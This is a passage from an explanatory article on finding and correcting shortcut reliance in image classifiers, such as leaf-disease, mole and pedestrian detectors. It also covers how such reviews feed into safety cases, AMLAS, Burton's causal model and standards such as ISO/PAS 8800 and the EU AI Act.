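| Penalty on the marked input | 0.1 × (−0.8 × 2.0)² = 0.256 | 0.1 × (−0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.003 |
| Penalty on large parameters | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.401 | 0.148 |

Without the second term the models would tie at 0.145.

Engineers usually choose a value such as λ<sub>1</sub> by measuring accuracy on held-out images. If those images share the confounder, this method may select a model that still uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms are of similar size.

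They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit only during training. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as for that type of network on digits without squares. In a simpler test with coloured pixels, marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the model switch rules. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

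If no expert can mark images in advance, the team can train a second model, penalizing its gradients wherever the first model's were largest. The second model has to find other evidence, and an expert can choose between the two. On the digits, the second model already ignored the squares well enough to reach normal accuracy.

A mask can only mark a region of an image, so an expert can mask a ruler beside a mole but not a pink tint that also covers the mole.

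### Correcting a model of sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues made this kind of marking part of a cycle called explanatory interactive learning. The model predicts a label for an image and shows an explanation, the expert corrects either or both, and the team retrains the model. The expert can therefore flag a correct label that has a wrong explanation, which she would miss if she only checked labels.

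One test used discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some from plants infected with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel, and a camera recorded them at many wavelengths, including infrared. A network distinguished healthy from infected samples with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), suspiciously high for a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the leaf to classify healthy samples but on the gel to classify infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. The gel did reflect light differently around infected leaves.

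A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the team masked everything except the leaf in each image. This was a single simulated round of the cycle. The team then retrained the network with a version of the penalty that acts on its last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses to produce its heatmaps. They tested both networks on the original images and on copies with a uniform background.

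| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network's heatmaps highlighted the leaf, and often the disease spots on it. The corrected network scored lower on the original images, but that is no reason to prefer the old network, which did no better than guessing on one set of altered images.

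The network could also classify infected leaves without visible spots. This may be early detection, but the mask can't rule out a confounder inside the leaf. The researchers sprayed the infected plants with spores and kept them in humid plastic bags for two days, but left the healthy plants untreated, so a network could learn a trace of that treatment. Plants sprayed without spores and bagged in the same way would be a suitable control.

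The repair failed for a network that received only ordinary colour images. Its accuracy changed little, from 89% to 87%, and its heatmaps still highlighted the background in some cases, although the team tried values of λ<sub>1</sub> from 0.1 to 1,000. A penalty can discourage a network from using the wrong evidence, but the images must contain other evidence it can use. The corrected multi-wavelength network mainly used light outside the visible range, so the colour images probably contained too little evidence in the leaf to replace the gel.

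An expert who approves features instead of rejecting them risks suppressing real signs that are missing from the approved list. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed penalties on every feature that experts had not confirmed as a cause of the outcome. If a real but unlisted sign always occurs with a shortcut, one common penalty may keep the shortcut and drop the sign, while another reduces the influence of both. A dermatologist who listed only the textbook signs of melanoma could therefore suppress a real sign that textbooks omit.

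### Letting software propose the edits

*Peel, Don't Whack* tries to transfer most of this work to software. Its method, Peel, has a version that starts from the model's own mistakes:

1. Software compares images the model gets wrong, or barely right, with training images it classifies correctly and most confidently. An AI model writes captions for both sets, and a language model turns the differences into suspected cues, such as "water background".
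2. An editing tool adds or removes each suspected cue. Another AI model, the validator, rejects edits that appear to have changed the object itself.
3. The software keeps a cue only if editing it changes the model's output more than control edits do. An audit of a sample of the accepted edits then discards unreliable types of edit.
4. The team retrains the model on images in which the remaining cues vary at random, and repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

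The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on six datasets. CelebA consists of portraits in which blond hair is linked to gender, and Spawrious has misleading backgrounds. Unlike Peel, group DRO and last-layer retraining used labels for the cues.

| Dataset | No repair | Peel, exact edits | Peel, generated edits | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 92.2 |
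| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | – | 42.8 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | – | 73.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | – | 46.5 | 40.2 | 44.1 |

The exact edits came from a library of the operations that define the benchmarks' own shortcuts, so the software only had to choose the right ones from a short list. A hospital has no such library, so the column for generated edits is closer to what it could expect. With those edits, Peel did better than leaving the model unrepaired on five of six datasets, but much worse than last-layer retraining on four. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14 to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background as intended. For the portraits, no run kept an edit that changed gender itself.

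Validators cause the most harm when they accept an edit that changed the object but not the label. If a new bird appears under the old label, the network learns to ignore the bird. In the Waterbirds images with watermarks, randomising only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%. When 5% of the edits contained the wrong bird, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%.

The reason is that the remaining shortcut competes with the bird. The watermark agreed with the label in 90% of the images. If more than 10% of the edits contain the wrong bird, the bird becomes a less reliable guide than the watermark. In general, for a perfectly reliable object and one remaining shortcut that agrees with the label in a share ρ of images, the tolerable error rate is

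δ* = 1 − ρ.

In practice, accuracy broke down at around 3%, which the paper attributes after the fact to the rarity of waterbirds in the data. With both cues randomised, accuracy did not break down until about 21%.

People therefore need to check many edits. If an expert examines 50 accepted edits and finds no error, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). To rule out a rate of 3%, she would need to examine about 100 edits without finding an error.

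### When one shortcut replaces another

Fixing a model's reliance on one shortcut can make it less accurate when another shortcut is misleading. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading.

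| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When group DRO was given labels for only one of the two cues, it reduced the harm from that cue but more than doubled the harm from the other. The three other methods that Li and colleagues tested with such labels showed the same pattern.

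*Peel, Don't Whack* explains part of this with a simple model in which each cue adds votes for "pedestrian" when it is present and subtracts the same number when it is absent. Suppose a body is worth 2 votes, a crosswalk 2 and a town-centre background 3, and the detector reports a pedestrian when the total is positive. A person on a crosswalk outside town gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the detector reports her. If the team makes the detector ignore crosswalks, she gets 2 − 3 = −1, and it misses her. The detector relies on the background no more than before, but the crosswalk no longer makes up for the missing town centre. The total for a person outside town without a crosswalk rises from 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 to −1, but the detector still misses her.

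Under this model, each further repair should help the worst-off group, or at least not harm it, but some other groups may do worse. The UrbanCars results fit this prediction, since accuracy fell less in every row when both cues were misleading. In the Waterbirds images with watermarks, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Competition between cues during training may add to the effect. *MiMu* (2025) reports that adding a watermark shortcut to training images reduced a model's reliance on the background, so removing one cue may also increase reliance on another.

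The practical answer is to correct the model's reliance on all known cues together. Li and colleagues did this by editing each cue individually, training a separate final layer for each type of edit and combining the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops in accuracy to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method does not correct reliance on cues that nobody has found.

### When only the explanation changes

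Gradients describe only how a model responds to tiny changes in its input. A model can therefore satisfy a penalty on gradients by ignoring slight changes in a crosswalk's brightness while depending strongly on whether the crosswalk is present. Erasing the crosswalk would then still change the answer.

A clean heatmap after such a repair is therefore weak evidence, especially if the repair trained the model to produce it. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) repeated the experiment on digits with grey squares and measured how much of the square different heatmaps highlighted. One of the heatmap methods, LIME, hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

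| | No repair | Penalty on gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Highlighted by Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| Highlighted by LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

Each penalty worked best on the type of heatmap it penalised. The accuracy shows that both repairs largely succeeded, since a network trained without squares also scored 98.8%. But a reviewer who looked only at the penalised heatmap would have thought the square had lost all influence, while one who looked only at the LIME explanation would have thought it still had a lot.

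Better accuracy doesn't prove that the model's reasons have improved either. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that train a model to use the regions people consider relevant when it answers questions about pictures. On a test that penalises guessing the most common answer, the methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Training with irrelevant regions gave 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions did just as well. The gain came from disrupting what the model had learned about common answers, and people's judgements of which regions were relevant contributed almost nothing.

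### Checking the repair

The team has to review a repaired model as a new model, on images that were not used in the repair, and should repeat the original intervention with the same controls. If erasing the crosswalk lowered the pedestrian score by 0.37 before the repair and by 0.02 afterwards, with a standard error of 0.02, the remaining effect could still be about 0.06. A driving-safety specialist should decide before the test whether an effect of that size is acceptable.

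The team also needs to test the other cues, separately and in combination, because average accuracy would hide a loss in one group. Repeating the repair with randomly placed masks shows whether the expert's marks caused the improvement. Training several copies with different random seeds shows whether the repair works reliably.

If the model fails these checks, the team can restrict its use. A clinic could photograph moles only under a standard lamp and without rulers, because staff can see whether they have met those conditions. A hospital could restrict a model that relies on chest drains to patients who have one, but the model would then be useful for searching an archive and not for diagnosing new cases. No such restriction would make a pedestrian detector that relies on crosswalks safe, because a car can't avoid every road where someone might cross elsewhere.

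Withdrawing a model also has a cost, because users lose its correct answers. The trial of hospital clinicians, in which the standard model's ratings raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased model's lowered it by 11.3, gives a rough idea of the balance. If q is the probability that a model is biased in this way, the expected change is

2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q,

which is negative when q exceeds about 20%. On those figures, a hospital with a one-in-four suspicion that a repair had failed would do better to switch the model off until it had checked.

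## What can such a review contribute to a safety case?

After reviewing and repairing a model, a team usually has to convince someone else, such as a regulator, that the system is safe enough to use. In many industries, developers do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a structured argument for a system's safety that has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, unlike a checklist or a collection of test reports. Researchers have little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

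### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that include machine learning. In these templates, a claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is factual material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer divides it into narrower claims until each one can be checked directly against evidence.

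The templates also record defeaters, stated grounds for doubting a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as finding that every pedestrian in the test stood on a crosswalk. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters by writing a counter-case, which is an attempt to refute the claim.

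The template for a camera-based sensor covers a model's reasons under the claim that the training data are adequate. One of the defeaters listed there is "irrelevant features dominate algorithm", which describes a shortcut. A later table matches the sensor's defeaters with possible remedies but has no row for this one. The closest row concerns data that lack the relevant features. Its remedies include adding data and comparing how features are distributed, but neither would show whether the trained model depends on a crosswalk. A joint review by domain and perception experts could fill this gap.

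The defeater belongs under claims about the trained model as well as under data adequacy. Retraining can change which features a model relies on, so the team has to answer the defeater again for each newly trained model.

### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the team in the invented road example has repaired its detector and wants to use it in a new district, where most people cross away from crosswalks. The part of its safety case about crosswalks might look like this.

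| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, the detector finds pedestrians in the new district as reliably away from crosswalks as on them. |
| Original evidence | The detector was right on 90% of a random sample of frames from the old district. |
| Defeater | Crosswalks predicted the label in 90% of the original training frames, so the detector may be responding to them. |
| Rule (driving-safety specialist) | A crosswalk must not affect whether the detector reports a person. |
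| Evidence from edited frames (perception expert) | Erasing the crosswalk from 100 frames lowered the pedestrian score by 0.02 on average, net of the control, with a standard error of 0.02. Painting crosswalks onto 300 empty roads caused no false reports. |
| Evidence from the new district | The detector found 90 of 100 pedestrians on crosswalks and 360 of 400 away from them. |
| Remaining doubt | The effect on the score could be as large as 0.06, and the two detection rates could differ by about 7 percentage points. The team has not tested other town-centre cues, such as shop fronts. |

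The defeater was undercutting at first, because nobody knew whether the detector relied on crosswalks to detect people. If the edited frames had shown a large effect and the detector had missed most people away from crosswalks, the defeater would have become rebutting, and the team would have had to withdraw the claim.

The safety case includes the remaining doubt, so a regulator can decide whether to accept it. It is hard to say how much the review should raise confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from defeaters as very much a research topic. In many cases, people will simply judge whether a doubt is still significant.

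### Applying results to untested conditions

In the fragment, the count from the new district is stronger evidence for the claim than the edited frames, because it measures detection directly. The edited frames are more useful when the team considers a third district, where it has no data. If q is the share of pedestrians who are on a crosswalk, the overall detection rate is

R = q × r<sub>on</sub> + (1 − q) × r<sub>off</sub>,

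where r<sub>on</sub> and r<sub>off</sub> are the detection rates on and away from crosswalks. For the crosswalk detector in the original example, these rates are 100% and 0%, so R equals q. For the shape detector, both rates are 90%, so a change in q makes no difference.

Evidence that a detector ignores crosswalks supports applying its measured rate to a district with fewer of them, but it doesn't rule out other differences between districts. For example, people who cross mid-block often step out from between parked cars, and the detector may still miss them because the cars hide their legs.

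A review can also help the team decide what to test next. In the old district, a random sample of 500 pedestrians would include only about 50 away from a crosswalk. If the true detection rate for that group were 90%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the team suspects that crosswalks matter and collects 250 such cases instead, the margin falls to about 4 points.

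### Why a review can't provide a failure rate

A regulator may want to know how often the detector will miss a pedestrian. The edited frames don't measure this, because a drop of 0.02 in a score is not a probability of missing someone. The shape detector doesn't use crosswalks at all and still misses one pedestrian in ten. A detector can rely on exactly the features that a driving-safety specialist would choose and still fail in fog, or when a person is too far away.

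To estimate a failure rate, the team has to count failures in a representative sample of real encounters. If it observes no failures in n independent encounters, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly

3 / n.

Showing that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than one in a million takes about three million. Edited frames can't replace these encounters, because the team chose them to test a suspicion rather than to represent ordinary traffic.

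A review can still show whether a measured rate can be trusted. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) found that safety arguments with a numerical target rested mainly on statistical testing. It warned that developers overestimate safety if they ignore the quality of the test data or the chance that the system will operate outside its intended scope. If a review finds that a system relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and most pedestrians in the test data were standing on one, the review has identified a flaw in that data.

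### AMLAS

Two well-known methods for building safety cases for machine learning leave room for this kind of evidence, though neither was designed around it. The first is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case:

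1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that apply to the learned component.
2. Translate those into requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the design decisions.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Deploy it, test it in the complete system and monitor it.

Their main example is a detector for stop signs. It must find a sign in 95% of the frames that have one within 80 metres, and perform well across listed variations in rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Domain experts help set the range of each variation and choose difficult combinations for the verification images. The method does not require anyone to find out which features the detector uses. Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability only in stage 4, as one of the practical considerations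 developers weigh alongside safety.

The team in the road example could add its review at stage 2, where the domain expert's list of features that must not matter would become a requirement that the detector perform equally well with and without a crosswalk. The experiment with erased crosswalks would be verification evidence in stage 5.

A confounder could easily go unnoticed in Stage 3. The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the stop-sign example, balance means an equal number of images for each type of sign, and completeness means examples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. The invented road data would satisfy both criteria, even if crosswalks were a listed condition, because half of the 1,000 frames show a pedestrian and all four combinations of pedestrian and crosswalk occur. Yet a crosswalk predicts the label in 90% of the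 frames. The team would need a further requirement that limits how strongly any listed feature predicts the label.

Stage 6 matters because some problems appear only in use. One application of AMLAS concerned software that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Deploying the software revealed a hazard that the design stages had missed, in which it classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. A test that counted only correct classifications would not have detected this.

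### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts by describing how a fault leads to harm. A cause, such as unsuitable training data, produces a weakness in the model. Certain inputs trigger the weakness, causing an error, which becomes a safety failure if nothing later in the system compensates for it. In the crosswalk example, the recording location is the cause and reliance on crosswalks is the weakness. A person crossing elsewhere triggers the weakness, and the missed detection becomes a safety failure if the radar misses her too.

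The safety case has to show that such failures are rare enough. If the system must meet a guarantee G whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions A, the measured failure rate is

λ = (number of inputs that satisfy A but break G) / (number of inputs that satisfy A),

and 1 − λ must exceed a threshold set in advance. Burton divides the evidence into four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate
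- tests of specific weaknesses in the model
- measures that catch errors during operation, such as a comparison with radar
- measures during design, such as better training data.

The experiment with erased crosswalks belongs in the second category, along with other tests that change inputs to find what triggers errors. Heatmaps also belong there, but Burton cautions that they may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, and treats them as a complement to other tests. Collecting more frames of people away from crosswalks would be a measure taken during design. Burton doesn't expect any one category to be convincing alone. He calls the inference from test results to real performance a "leap of faith" that the combined evidence should make as small as possible.

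An excerpt from Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives. The crosswalk detector shows that these correlations also cause missed pedestrians. A safety case should list both effects, especially since Burton notes that missed detections can be more dangerous than false positives and harder for later checks to catch.

### Should explainability be a requirement?

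Some safety engineers consider it a serious problem that nobody can explain how a network reaches its outputs. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), who work at the car supplier Bosch, include "incomprehensibility" among the 14 safety concerns they list in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. A safety argument should identify the sources of error and show how the developer has dealt with them. If engineers don't understand the network, they can do little more than test it statistically.

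The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that validation must check directly whether learned components have relied on shortcuts. It cites a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It therefore considers it important that engineers can examine which inputs or image regions are responsible for a prediction. It also recommends tests that change backgrounds or other irrelevant inputs. It acknowledges that explanation tools and the design of test data need to improve before developers can check for shortcuts well.

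Others doubt that explanations are good enough to serve as safety evidence. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepted that a precise and correct explanation would give a certification authority confidence, but noted that developers lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct. Experiments that edit the input or plant known shortcuts can now partly show this, though only for features that somebody has thought to test. Developers have also built safety cases without explanations of the model's outputs, such as the one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

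These sceptics would instead measure how often the model fails and limit the harm when it does. Burton expects safety cases for machine learning to need statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate. Some engineers would go further and trust the learned component as little as possible, surrounding it with other sensors and with monitors that check its outputs while the system runs. A clear advantage is that a team can measure how many errors a monitor catches without understanding why the model made them.

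But statistical testing can leave a lot of uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle whose drivers had to take control 110 times in 1.4 million miles. Their example claim from such data is 95% confidence that the vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles, whereas conventional vehicles in the United States have about two.

Redundancy also depends partly on the models' reasons. In another of their examples, two detectors with different cameras each find 85% of vehicles. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is

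0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02.

If both fail for the same reason, the probability that they fail together could be as high as 0.15. For example, two pedestrian detectors trained on the same town-centre images might both miss people away from crosswalks. Counting shared errors would reveal this only if the test included enough people away from crosswalks. By reviewing the detectors' reasons, the team could learn that the test needs to include them.

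Monitors have a similar weakness. Many of them flag inputs unlike the training data, but the National Academies warn that networks may not represent features that did not vary in that data. Such a monitor might also raise no alarm when the detector misses a person on an ordinary stretch of road, because the scene resembles the training data.

It seems better to require developers to name the features that must not affect a model's decisions, and to report what happens when they change those features, than to require in general that models be explainable. A developer could meet the general requirement with a plausible heatmap or a fluent sentence. Developers can test the named features without looking inside the model, and the results are statistics with error margins, which should satisfy many people who prefer testing.

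### What standards and laws require

The main international document on AI safety in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its introduction states that detailed requirements are not possible because AI applications vary so much and change so quickly. The document focuses instead on principles for a safety argument specific to each project.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. One is that verification must provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on crosswalks would clearly be an unintended property, but the requirement doesn't mention the reasons for a model's decisions. None of the listed requirements calls for a review by domain experts, although experts help to choose difficult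 test images in Hawkins's worked example. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and abandoned a proposal for a second part a month later.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the developer to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause states a requirement and adds prompts to keep developers from overlooking something important. The lists of prompts are not meant to be complete. A team can therefore record a suspected shortcut as a doubt about a claim, but it has to work out for itself how to search for shortcuts.

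ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a more general specification, covers methods for evaluating explanations and the role of explainability in verification and validation. It gives guidance to many industries and doesn't set safety requirements for vehicles.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out objectives for explainability in a 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not binding law. The paper distinguishes explanations for people who develop, approve or investigate a system from explanations for people who operate it, such as pilots. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation and what expertise they are likely to have.

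The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends, but does not legally require, that manufacturers report performance for different groups of patients and tell users about a model's inputs and limitations. Under the guidance, clinical experts mainly establish the correct answers against which the manufacturer tests the device, and do not judge the reasons for its outputs.

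The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use a system. Developers will also have to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, The National Law Review reported that month. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own approval laws.

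The AI Act also requires competent people to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. These people may be domain experts, but overseeing individual decisions is a different task from reviewing a model before deployment. The trial of hospital clinicians suggests that such oversight is a poor way to catch a biased model.
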